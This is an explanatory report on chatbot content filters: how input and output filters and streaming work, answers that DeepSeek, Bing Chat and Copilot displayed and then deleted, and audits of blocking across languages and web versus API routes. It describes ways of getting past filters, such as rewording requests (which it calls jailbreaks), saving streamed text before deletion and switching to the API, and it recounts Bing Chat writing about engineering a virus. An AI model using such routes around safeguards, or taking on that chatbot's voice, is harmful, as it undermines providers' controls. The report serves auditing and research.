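# Rewording and partial answers: how language model content filters are passed, and how reliable the results are

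## Where a chatbot's topic restrictions sit

Chatbot services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek do not answer every question. Each service runs on a large language model, a program that generates text, and the company behind the service can restrict a topic in two places. It can train the model itself to decline certain requests (refusal training), or it can add content filters, separate components that check text and block what breaks a rule. Some users get past these restrictions by keeping the part of an answer that appeared before a filter stopped it, and others by rewording the question until they get an answer. It is harder to determine whether the resulting answers are accurate.

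Companies restrict topics partly because the law requires it. Chinese rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators reportedly ordered two sites to close in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. Microsoft and Google added limits on election topics in 2024 after outside tests and an inquiry from the European Commission, as Romano, Stanusch and colleagues recount in *Chatbots*. Dangerous information is another concern. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, give homemade bombs, biological weapons, hacking and scams as examples. Some restrictions protect the company itself. The categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on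 its Claude models, include requests that could help someone develop a competing model.

### From the question to the screen

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues sent 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, to five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They ran the whole set five times and located each block by comparing the text on the screen with the traffic between browser and server.

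The input filter is the first stage and checks the user's message before the model answers. If it blocks the message, the exchange ends with no search and no generated text. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions at this stage in all five runs, as one would expect of a filter that receives identical text every time.

Next the service may search the web and pass the results to the model. Qwen completed a search in 98 percent of the exchanges that passed its input filter, but DeepSeek did so in only 15 percent. Exchanges can also be blocked at this stage. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before returning any results, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after the results arrived but before the answer began. Ablove and colleagues also found that DeepSeek answered 22 percent of the questions on which it searched and 88 percent of those on which it did not.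 Searching may bring in material that triggers a filter, but DeepSeek may also have searched more often on more sensitive questions.

Text the user never typed, such as retrieved material, can cause a block by itself. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that its checks cover everything the model takes in, including search results, files and stored memory.

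The model then generates the answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one of the more likely ones and adds it to the text. It does not retrieve finished sentences from a store, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a statement is true. Each pick usually involves some chance, so two runs of the same question can diverge after a few words.

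Most services stream the text, showing it as the model generates it so that the reader can start at once. When the researchers asked Kimi what caused the Opium Wars, the first pieces to reach the browser were "The", " Op" and "ium".

The output filter checks the model's answer during or after generation. Streaming makes this harder, because a filter that acts before the last token can check only part of the answer. An answer that opens with the name of a poison may continue with first aid. OpenAI warns developers in its guide *Streaming API responses* that partial text may be harder to evaluate.

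A provider can respond by holding text back. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default mode in which the service collects a chunk of text, checks it and releases it if it passes. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous mode, which sends each token straight to the reader and checks the text afterwards. A warning then comes within about 1,000 characters (very roughly 170 English words) of the offending passage. OpenAI can delay the entire stream for a user whose requests look suspicious, and if the text fails the check, the user sees none of it.

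These choices determine whether there is a partial answer, meaning the part that reaches the user before a filter stops or removes the answer, and what it contains. Chunk-by-chunk checking leaves the user with passages that each passed, but if the filter runs behind the output, the user may also see the passage that broke the rule.

The last stage is display. The browser or app shows the text the server sends, and it can also hide or delete that text afterwards, as several Chinese services do.

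### How a filter decides

Providers add filters because trained models still give some prohibited answers. China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets a pass mark of 90 percent for a model's raw output, so up to one sampled answer in ten may contain a listed risk before filtering. A company that faces penalties for individual answers will want further safeguards, which is essentially how Ablove and colleagues explain the filters they found.

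The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks text containing a listed term. The reference methods in the Chinese standard call for at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The list should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight kinds of content contrary to "socialist core values", which range from subversion to pornography, and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the draft, the newsletter ChinaTalk observes that the keyword list covers only these two groups of risks, and takes this as a sign of how far politics drives the rules.

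Word lists are quick and easy to amend. One developer on Microsoft's community forum reported that the standard filter missed a Cantonese expression for self-harm, and that a list with a single entry blocked it. But a list matches strings of characters, so it blocks a historian's question as well as a propagandist's if both contain the term, and it misses a sentence that conveys the same thing in unlisted words.

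A trained classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns text to categories, commonly with a score for how likely or how severe a violation is. People label many examples as acceptable or not, and training adjusts the classifier to match their labels. It can then classify sentences that nobody listed, though its results still depend on those examples. Microsoft runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through several such classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers can set the severity level separately for prompts and answers, so a sentence that passes in a prompt may fail in an answer.

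The third kind uses a second language model to judge the message, either alone or together with the answer. Romano and colleagues mention one such tool, WildGuard, which assesses whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. A judge model can take more context into account than a word list can, but it has to run on every exchange, which often makes the user wait longer.

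Classifiers and judges that produce a score need a threshold above which the service blocks a message. A lower threshold misses fewer violations (false negatives) but blocks more harmless messages (false positives). Because violations are rare, even a small error rate on harmless messages can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. Suppose 100 messages out of 100,000 break a rule. A filter that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will block 999 harmless messages. If the provider raises the threshold until the filter flags only 0.1 percent of harmless messages, it will wrongly block about 100, but it might catch only 70 of the violations.

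Real services face the same trade-off. Anthropic acknowledges that benign work can trigger its filters for cybersecurity, biology and machine learning. Its billing rules are rough evidence of where the errors occur. It charges for requests blocked before any output in biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, presumably because more of them are mistakes. The Chinese standard is also meant to limit overblocking. Providers are to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, the latter on subjects that include China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

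### Four reasons for a missing answer

A chatbot may give no answer, or an evasive one, because its training data lacked the facts. Ji and colleagues note that a model is extremely unlikely to produce a word that never appears in its training text. Developers can create such gaps on purpose by filtering the data. The Chinese standard calls for providers to filter all training data and to reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". However, Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to remove a subject completely at the scale of modern training sets. A model that lacks the facts can also still string likely tokens together into a fluent but false answer.

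Training may instead have changed what the model does with facts it has. After the first round of training on general text, developers commonly have people rank sample answers. A second model learns from these rankings to score answers, and further training makes the chatbot's model more likely to give answers that score well. If the rankers prefer refusals on some topic, the model becomes likely to refuse questions about it, even though it may have learned a lot about that topic in the earlier training.

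OpenAI says its older refusal training taught models to either comply fully or refuse, which worked badly for questions that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. With GPT-5 the company switched to what it calls safe-completions, training that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on classifying the user's intent. A user may now get a general answer that leaves out the risky detail, with no refusal to show that anything is missing. Trained suppression, where training makes a model withhold or misstate facts it can sometimes state correctly, is even harder to notice because the result may read like any other reply.

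Or a filter blocked the text. The model may have been halfway through a correct answer, or it may never have received the question.

Finally, the interface may have hidden an answer that the service delivered. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who the leader of China is. The server sent the browser a complete reply naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a content warning.

Only the first of these explanations means that the model cannot state the facts under any phrasing. The other three leave open whether it can. An input block, for instance, is not evidence either way, because the model generated nothing.

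It can be hard to tell the explanations apart from the outside. Developers get some help, since Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates classifier blocks, which carry a machine-readable label, from refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. People using a chat window usually see less. DeepSeek blocked inputs without a warning or pop-up, and the researchers needed the network traffic to distinguish these blocks from trained refusals. A service may also answer with a different model, and if it doesn't tell users, a tester could easily credit one model with another's answer. Anthropic did not at first show users when safeguards on frontier AI development affected their requests to Claude Fable 5. After criticism in June 2026, it told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly pass to an older model, Opus 4.8.

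### Partial answers and rewording

Keeping a partial answer means reading or saving the text that arrived before a filter stopped or removed the rest. Rewording means putting a request in other words while trying to keep its meaning, by hand or with another language model. Any input that gets a model or service to answer what it is meant to refuse is called a jailbreak, including a reworded request.

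Rewording can be legitimate, and providers recommend it after a false alarm. Anthropic tells users that editing the previous message often helps. OpenAI suggests a narrower request in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, but adds that new wording "does not change whether a request is allowed". That rule is sensible for people, who know what they want, but a filter has to infer what they want from their words. Some providers also use rewording as a defence, with a second language model rewriting the user's prompt before it reaches the main one. Ji and colleagues think this may give some protection against jailbreaks.

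Users' motives vary. Some are curious about what lies behind a refusal, some want an ordinary fact that their government restricts, and some want help with a crime. Security researchers and biologists run into filters during legitimate work. Journalists and auditors test services to find out what the restrictions cover. For example, AI Forensics, the organisation behind Romano and colleagues' report, worked with the Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur and found that chatbots repeatedly suggested disinformation as a campaign strategy for the 2024 European elections.

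Providers cannot easily distinguish these groups by their messages, so they also watch for repeated requests. OpenAI warns organisations whose requests repeatedly reach its high-risk thresholds. If the requests continue, it cuts off their access to GPT-5, usually after seven days. It runs a separate access programme for life scientists whose work needs a less restricted model.

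## Answers that appear and then disappear

In late January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and many new users watched it delete its own answers. Meyer (2025) tried the app for Fortune magazine in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*. When he asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it began to write about the 1989 massacre, in which Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters. Then a stock message replaced the text: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When Meyer asked about the suppression of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in Xinjiang, the app wrote paragraphs on human rights violations before the same message replaced them.

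Li (2025) tested DeepSeek more fully, in Chinese and English, for *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, which the German broadcaster DW published on 31 January. In English, the chatbot wrote 662 words on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, 677 on the camps in Xinjiang and about 800 on Tibet and the Dalai Lama, and each answer disappeared within seconds. In Chinese, it gave the official position on all three topics, and Li mentions no deletions.

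Few people could have read far. Someone reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute gets through eight words in two seconds, plus whatever they read while the text was still arriving. But a screenshot or a quick copy saves everything on the page, and Li advises people who use DeepSeek in English to save their answers fast. Li's article quotes sentences from the deleted answers, so DW's readers could still see parts of them.

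Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had done the same thing two years earlier. Roose's *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (February 2023) described two hours with a test version. When Roose pressed the chatbot to describe its hidden desires, it wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus, or persuade an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. What seemed to be a safety filter immediately deleted the message. According to the British radio station LBC, the replacement began, "Sorry, I don't have enough knowledge to talk about this."

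Filters also delete harmless answers. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* reports that a Reddit user asked Copilot, another Microsoft chatbot, to define a slang word for large buttocks. Copilot gave a sound definition, stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and suggested a different topic.

DeepSeek's app kept deleting answers after the first reports. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* covers tests of DeepSeek and two other Chinese chatbots in the second half of 2025. When the testers asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, and then the entire text vanished just as the surname "Liu" appeared. The next name was evidently Liu Xiaobo, the writer and human rights defender who won the Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. Liu is one of the most common surnames in China,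 so the surname alone can hardly have triggered the filter. The filter may have received the full name before the screen showed it, or it may have judged the surname together with the list of laureates.

The most recent case dates from November 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports on a test of nine models, four of them Chinese, with questions in Spanish and Chinese about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then disappeared.

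### How often five Chinese services blocked answers

Individual cases show that services delete answers, but reveal little about how often. The March 2025 study by Ablove and colleagues provides rates for five Chinese services. The researchers wrote 80 questions with three experts on information controls in China, aiming for a mix of blocked and permitted answers. A program typed each question into the service's web page at a human pace and saved what the page displayed. It opened a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not influence the result. All five services had web search switched on.

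Because the researchers also decrypted the traffic from the server, they could read text that the page displayed for only a moment or not at all. They put 80 questions to each service in three languages, five times each, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service.

The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once in the five runs, at any stage from input to output.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
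|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

This table includes every question that was blocked at least once in five runs, so the services look stricter here than they would to someone who asks once. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 percent of the questions at least once but only 504 of the 1,200 attempts, or 42 percent. On average, the questions it blocked at least once went unblocked in nearly half of their runs. Kimi blocked 49 percent of the questions at least once and 32 percent of the attempts.

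The table also leaves out refusals generated by the models themselves. The researchers found 57 of these in standard wording, 36 from DeepSeek. A service with few blocks may still give users the official line. Qwen blocked only about a quarter of the questions, but when Reporters Without Borders asked it about reports of concentration camps in Xinjiang, it called them "baseless speculation". That answer may well be trained suppression.

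Output blocks were much less regular than input blocks, which four of the services repeated in every run. Only 29 of the 349 questions blocked at the output stage, or 8 percent, met such a block in all five runs. (The total exceeds 240 because the researchers counted a question separately for each service that blocked it.)

This likely happens because the model writes a new answer each time, and only some versions contain a phrase that triggers the filter. Ablove and colleagues found that output filters blocked answers most consistently when almost any answer had to include the sensitive material. "Who is the leader of China?" is hard to answer without naming Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek's output filter blocked the answer in at least four of five runs in each language. Baidu-Chat was about as consistent when asked about the sources of tension between the United States and China, a question that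 brings up territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

Single tests are unreliable when a filter blocks the same question in some runs but not others. Suppose the output filter has a 50 percent chance of blocking a question in each run, independently of the other runs. Over five runs, there is a 97 percent chance that it blocks the question at least once, but only a 3 percent chance that it blocks it every time. A journalist who asks once might report that the service censors the topic, while a colleague who asks an hour later reports that it doesn't.

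An input block leaves no partial answer to save. Input blocks made up 89 percent of Doubao's blocks and 74 percent of Qwen's. Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek blocked mostly at the output stage, and so did Kimi by a narrow margin.

In January, Li saw the DeepSeek app begin an answer about Tiananmen Square in both languages and then stop. In the March study, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at the input stage in both forms of Chinese, before any answer could appear. DeepSeek may have tightened its input filter between the two tests, or Li may have worded the question differently.

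#### What reached the browser

Every service had already sent some or all of the answer to the browser when its output filter was triggered. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sometimes showed the text for a moment and then replaced it with an error message. Doubao stopped partway through and added a stock apology that looked like part of the answer. Baidu-Chat's server sent the complete answer, but the page displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. In other cases, Baidu-Chat and Qwen left the whole answer on the page and added a warning.

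Ablove and colleagues compared the lengths of blocked and successful answers to estimate how much of each blocked answer had reached the browser. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the average lengths were close, so the researchers concluded that the browser had received almost the entire answer. Kimi's blocked answers were clearly shorter than its successful ones.

The conclusion is plausible, though the comparison is indirect. Nobody knows how long a blocked answer would have become, and answers to sensitive questions may run longer than others. DeepSeek's blocked answers also varied much more in length than its successful ones, so many could have been short fragments even though their average length was close to that of a complete answer. Still, the conclusion fits Li's experience of long English answers that disappeared only once they were finished.

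The browser also received search results, though the page did not always display them. If a service blocked an exchange after the search, it had already sent the links, an average of 27 per question for Kimi, 24 for Baidu-Chat and 18 for DeepSeek. The researchers compiled the ten most common web domains for each service, 33 in all, and found that China's national firewall blocks seven of them, including Wikipedia and the New York Times. Such links may be more useful than a fragment of an answer because they lead to named sources that a reader can check.

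DeepSeek blocked most exchanges in which its search returned foreign sites. It blocked 28 of the 33 exchanges with Wikipedia links, while Qwen blocked 34 of 373. A provider can evidently let its service search foreign sites without deleting most of the answers.

Changes of wording got past all the input and output filters that the researchers tested.

The researchers had to infer blocks by Baidu-Chat and Doubao from signs such as a pop-up that suggests a new topic, because neither service sends an explicit error message. They chose questions to provoke the filters, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. A smaller test on public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found input blocks just as consistent as in the main study, but the researchers report no tests from mainland China. The services have also changed since the study, which covered DeepSeek's V3 model. By April 2026, DeepSeek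 had released a preview of V4, according to DW.

### Delay against exposure

A provider that streams answers has to weigh speed against the risk of showing forbidden text. In a hypothetical example, a model generates 50 tokens a second, and a filter takes half a second to check the text after every 100 tokens.

If the service shows each token as soon as the model generates it, the first 100 tokens are on the screen after two seconds, when the first check starts. The model generates another 25 during the check. If the text fails, the service removes it at 2.5 seconds, by which time up to 125 tokens, or roughly 95 English words, have appeared.

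The same maximum applies when the forbidden passage starts later in the answer, counted from its first word. If that word is token 101, the check that catches it starts at token 200 and ends at token 225, so 125 tokens of the passage appear. If it is token 100, the check starts at that token and ends at token 125, so only 26 tokens appear.

The service can prevent this exposure by holding each block of 100 tokens until the filter has cleared it. The user then waits 2.5 seconds for the first words, which is the delay they are most likely to notice. After that, the filter checks each block while the model generates the next, so 100 tokens arrive every two seconds and the answer finishes only half a second later than it would without the hold.

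Suppose the model generates *r* tokens a second, and the filter checks every *c* tokens and takes *d* seconds per check. If the service shows text immediately, up to *c* + *rd* tokens appear before removal. If it holds text until the filter has checked it, the first words appear after *c*/*r* + *d* seconds. The number of unchecked tokens is *r* times this delay (50 × 2.5 = 125), so the service can either show the reader up to 125 unchecked tokens or make the reader wait the 2.5 seconds it takes to generate that many.

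With smaller blocks, checked every 50 tokens, the exposure falls to 75 tokens and the initial wait to 1.5 seconds. But the provider pays for twice as many checks, and the filter has less text for its first decision. A filter that checks only the complete answer has the full context, but holding a 600-token answer until that check would keep the user waiting 12.5 seconds. Without holding, the user would see the entire answer before the service deleted it.

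DeepSeek's early behaviour looks like this last case, because a filter that checked every 100 tokens would normally have stopped a 677-word answer on the Xinjiang camps long before the end. But the list of Nobel laureates vanished halfway through, so by the second half of 2025 DeepSeek was probably also checking answers while the model generated them.

Providers have a commercial reason to let users see some answers before the filter removes them. Ablove and colleagues point out that a service has to balance how well its filter works against how quickly it answers, and that Chinese companies are competing with foreign ones while complying with domestic censorship rules.

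Deleting a passage after it has appeared may stop casual readers from taking it in, but it does nothing against a person who records the screen. If the answer is politically embarrassing, one screenshot on social media may be enough to cause the trouble the provider wanted to avoid.

Providers also have to hold text back on the server. Baidu-Chat's page hid most of the blocked answers, but the full text had already reached the user's computer. In the November 2026 test, DeepSeek's app also showed the model's reasoning, which it generates before the answer, and AIthropology Lab saved some of it within seconds. A provider that holds back the answer but streams the reasoning may expose much the same content.

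### What a partial answer proves

A partial answer proves that the system's model received the question, along with whatever else the service had added to its input, and generated that text in response. So in that exchange, no input filter blocked the question and the model did not simply refuse.

An answer that appears and then disappears can also show that the official explanation is wrong. Bing Chat's replacement message said the chatbot didn't know about a subject it had just written about. Whatever the quality of that text, it didn't disappear because the chatbot lacked material.

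All this depends on the record being genuine. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and a single output is hard to reproduce because the next run may differ. Ablove and colleagues recorded the traffic from the server, repeated every question and published the data, which makes their evidence much stronger than a screenshot on social media.

A partial answer is not necessarily true, though people may be inclined to believe it because it was removed. Filters also remove official positions and invented material. In January 2025 the Daily Dot reported on a user who had asked DeepSeek whether Taiwan is a country. The app deleted its replies even though they suggested that Taiwan is part of China, which is the Chinese government's position. The filter may have responded to the subject, regardless of what the answer said.

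Bing Chat's deleted message is an even clearer example. Roose notes that the chatbot had no way to make a virus or steal codes, and he suspects that his questions about its dark side had made such text more likely. The deletion made the message seem like a revelation, but it was not evidence of a plan.

Answers that stay on the screen also contain errors, which is another reason for caution. In a PNAS Nexus study that tested Chinese and foreign models on more than 100 political questions, DeepSeek had an inaccuracy rate of 22 percent, compared with at most 10 percent for the models from outside China, according to Digi24's *Până unde merge cenzura în China*, a Romanian news report from February 2026. Deleted answers could be more or less reliable. They may be franker, but a model can also invent details about a sensitive event, and the answer may have been cut off before a qualification.

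A model can also contradict itself when asked the same question again. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, had been dismissed. Four answers acknowledged the dismissal and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. The fifth claimed that he had not been dismissed but had moved in a normal rotation of officials. Qwen's answers alone cannot establish which version is correct.

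A partial answer also does not prove that the model knew the facts from its training, because it may have been summarising a web page. For the November 2026 test, AIthropology Lab asked DeepSeek about the removal of feminist content from Weibo and similar Chinese sites. According to the reasoning that the testers saved, DeepSeek's search returned 29 results, and it opened five of these pages. One was a scholarly paper, another came from the South China Morning Post, and two were reports in Chinese on accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism". DeepSeek had begun to summarise these pages. The text is good evidence of what its search had retrieved, but gives little indication of what the model could have written without a search.

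Searches may cause many of the deletions. In the March 2025 study, DeepSeek's output filter blocked 74 percent of the exchanges with a completed search and 12 percent of those without one. DeepSeek seldom searched, but this difference was large enough that roughly half of the blocked answers had followed a search. Meyer and Li do not say whether search was on, so the deleted answers they report could have been written with or without it.

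A model that runs on the user's own computer without web access avoids this problem. Meyer tried a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. The answers did not pass through a company's server, and if the model had no web access, it must have generated them from what it had learned in training. But the app used a different model. DeepSeek made the small versions by training existing Qwen and Llama models to reproduce some of R1's abilities. Llama comes from the American company Meta, so a version built on it could have learned about Tiananmen before DeepSeek trained it.

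## Audits that change the wording, language or interface

Meyer tested DeepSeek in the app and on a laptop. The two tests differed in the model, the filters and perhaps the use of search, so nobody can tell which of these caused the different answers. An audit can be more precise if it changes one thing at a time. The auditor keeps the subject of a question fixed, changes its wording, language or the interface used to reach the model, and checks whether the service still blocks it. If the block disappears and nothing else changed, the block depended on the changed feature.

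Elections suit this method because an auditor can easily ask the same question about another country or in another language. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) discuss an election audit that AI Forensics ran in 2024. The audit measured only content filters, which they call "active" moderation, not restrictions trained into the model. Its main result is the moderation rate, the share of test questions on the restricted topic that a service blocks.

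### Election questions in ten languages

Microsoft and Google introduced their election restrictions in the spring of 2024. That July, Romano and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about the European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. They were not trying to get past the restrictions. Some questions asked for plain facts, such as how often elections take place, and others for a judgement, such as which candidate was the most corrupt. The researchers translated the questions into nine more languages with Google Translate and had native speakers check the translations. A program then put each of the 1,000 questions to Microsoft's Copilot twice, from Dutch internet addresses.

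Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 attempts about the EU election and 542 of the 1,000 about the US election. Both rates varied widely between languages.

| Language | EU election: moderation rate | US election: moderation rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | about 50% |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| Swedish | 20–30% | about 50% |
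| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| Greek | 20–30% | 20% |

The 62-point gap between English and German is far too large to be chance with 50 questions per language. The number of speakers doesn't explain it, because German has more native speakers in the EU than any other language, yet Copilot blocked far more questions in Polish. Stanusch and colleagues could only suggest possible reasons, such as a lack of data, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft.

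The researchers compared the two elections on 20 questions that existed in matching versions. The overall blocking rates were almost the same, 55 percent for the EU and 53 percent for the US, but individual languages differed in both directions. In Italian, Copilot blocked 95 percent of the EU questions and half of the US ones, while in Spanish the US rate was 39 points higher. A difference of 10 points is only two questions, so the smaller gaps mean little. The comparison may also be inexact, because Romano and colleagues describe the matching questions as the first 20, but only 13 of the first 20 in their printed list match, and the other matching pairs come further down.

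Another test changed only the name of the election. The researchers took ten questions about each election and tried five names for it in five languages, making 500 questions. Copilot blocked 81 percent of the questions that used "European parliamentary elections" and 62 percent of those that used "Euro elections". For the US election, the rates ranged from 84 to 98 percent. Each name appeared in about 50 questions, so the 19-point spread for the EU amounts to nine or ten questions. The filter may have missed the less common name more often because its developers had seen fewer examples of it, and no list can include every name for a subject.

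The choice of questions affected the moderation rate as much as the name did, so a moderation rate depends on the auditor's questions as well as on the service. Copilot blocked 71.8 percent of the EU questions in this smaller test, but only about half of the full EU set in the same five languages. All ten questions in the smaller test name the election, while 14 of the 50 in the full set ask about parties without mentioning an election.

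This complicates the audit's best-known comparison, in which Google's Gemini had a moderation rate of 98 percent and Copilot about 50 percent. The researchers tested Gemini by hand, with 100 questions in five languages. It refused all but two, both German requests to list the latest election news. It answered those with mostly irrelevant YouTube Music links, and may have mistaken the German verb "listen" (to list) for the English word. Copilot's figure comes from a larger set of questions in ten languages. Copilot blocked at least 90 percent of the questions in English, so most of the gap between the two came from other languages.

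ChatGPT had no separate block on election questions and answered most of the questions in detail. One answer claimed that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory, although five do.

### Web pages and programming interfaces

Developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. In July 2024, Romano and colleagues sent ten requests for campaign strategies to each of three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through the companies' APIs. Gemini's web version had refused all ten in April. None of the 110 API replies was a refusal, and several models answered a request for ways to dissuade Dutch people from voting.

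The two Gemini tests were three months apart, so the change of route was not the only difference between them. But Google's description of its policy supports the researchers' reading. A Google spokesperson said the company restricted election answers "on the Gemini app and web experience", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024). The restriction apparently applied to these products and not to the model that developers could use.

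AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* covers tests before three German state elections in September 2024. Gemini blocked election questions very effectively in the browser but answered them through the API, where 45 percent of its answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60 percent before the third. Other companies' products that use the API could therefore pass on answers to questions that Google blocked in its own chatbot.

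In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar difference on other sensitive subjects. During one week in October 2025, they put 100 statements and questions to both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the web page and once through the API. These were split evenly among religion, political ideologies, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as violence and drugs. Judges compared each pair of web and API answers and decided which was more moderated, if either. They could count a prominent content warning as moderation, as well as a block.

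Two of the researchers judged the pairs together. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, judged them separately.

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

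GPT-4o's figures (18 percent on the web for both services, and 9 and 13 percent through the API) are the shares of pairs in which one answer was more moderated than the other. The paper's abstract wrongly presents them as the rates at which each route moderated answers. GPT-4o found at least some moderation in 84 percent of Gemini's web answers and 75 percent of its API answers. For ChatGPT, the figures were 74 and 69 percent.

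GPT-4o's differences could also be due to chance. If the route made no difference, either answer in an unequal pair would be equally likely to be the more moderated one. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would then occur about 12 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47 percent. Claude's splits are far too uneven to be due to chance, but Claude often disagreed with the other judges. It agreed with the researchers on only 14 percent of the ChatGPT pairs.

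Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between judges, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For moderation, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 between pairs of judges, which is weak. A separate classifier that rated each answer individually reversed the result for Gemini, marking 89 percent of the API answers and 78 percent of the web answers as moderated. For ChatGPT, it marked 26 percent of the API answers and 86 percent of the web answers.

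All three judges leaned towards rating the web answers as stricter, but they disagreed so much about what counts as moderation that the size of the difference is unknown. The study also included no harmless questions, which would have shown whether the web and API answers differed in general. Gemini's API answers were on average 34 percent longer than its web answers, while ChatGPT's web answers were almost twice as long as its API answers. As the researchers point out, these differences in length suggest different settings for generating text, and a filter that only removes answers would not produce them.

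Auditors and companies can also disagree about the route used to reach a model. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers to questions about voting. Anthropic objected that the researchers had collected part of their data through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said that its own comparison of the two routes produced similar results. Both claims are hard to check without the paired answers.

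### What has become of the election restrictions

Microsoft's restriction both tightened and loosened within a few months. In August 2024, Copilot blocked about 35 percent of the questions on the German state elections. After AlgorithmWatch reported this to Microsoft, the rate rose to about 80 percent by late September. Blocking remained uneven, with rates as low as 2 percent for some questions about parties or candidates.

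At about the same time, Copilot's block on questions about the EU election weakened. Three months after the July audit, Stanusch and colleagues repeated the 50 EU questions in four languages, this time by hand. The moderation rate had fallen from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish. All four languages were now at roughly 30 percent, so Copilot had become more consistent, mainly by blocking less in the languages where it had been strictest. The researchers discovered the change only by chance. Microsoft may have relaxed the block because the election was over.

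Google kept its restriction longer. TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* reported in March 2025 that Gemini still avoided questions about elections and political figures. Later that year or in 2026, researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

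By the 2026 US midterm elections, Google had changed its policy. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced that Google would offer polling locations, registration deadlines and live results in its search products and the Gemini app. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, describe a similar trend at other leading providers. OpenAI supplies live vote counts from the Associated Press, and Anthropic shows a banner that links to a voting guide. Microsoft has published no separate election policy for Copilot. The study that NPR describes shows that Copilot no longer blocks all questions about voting, and found wrong or outdated information in one in four of its answers to them.

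### What a change in the block can mean

A separate filter would explain much of this evidence. A filter trained mostly on English examples could miss more questions in German, and a company can attach a filter to its web page but not to its API. But several other causes can produce the same pattern.

A web chatbot and an API can differ in their system prompts, the instructions that a provider or developer places before the user's message. A chatbot's system prompt may include an instruction to be careful about elections, while a developer who uses the API writes a different prompt or none at all. Lipphardt and colleagues added the same one-line instruction to both routes, but any instructions already in the web services remained. A web service may also use a different version of the model or search the web before answering.

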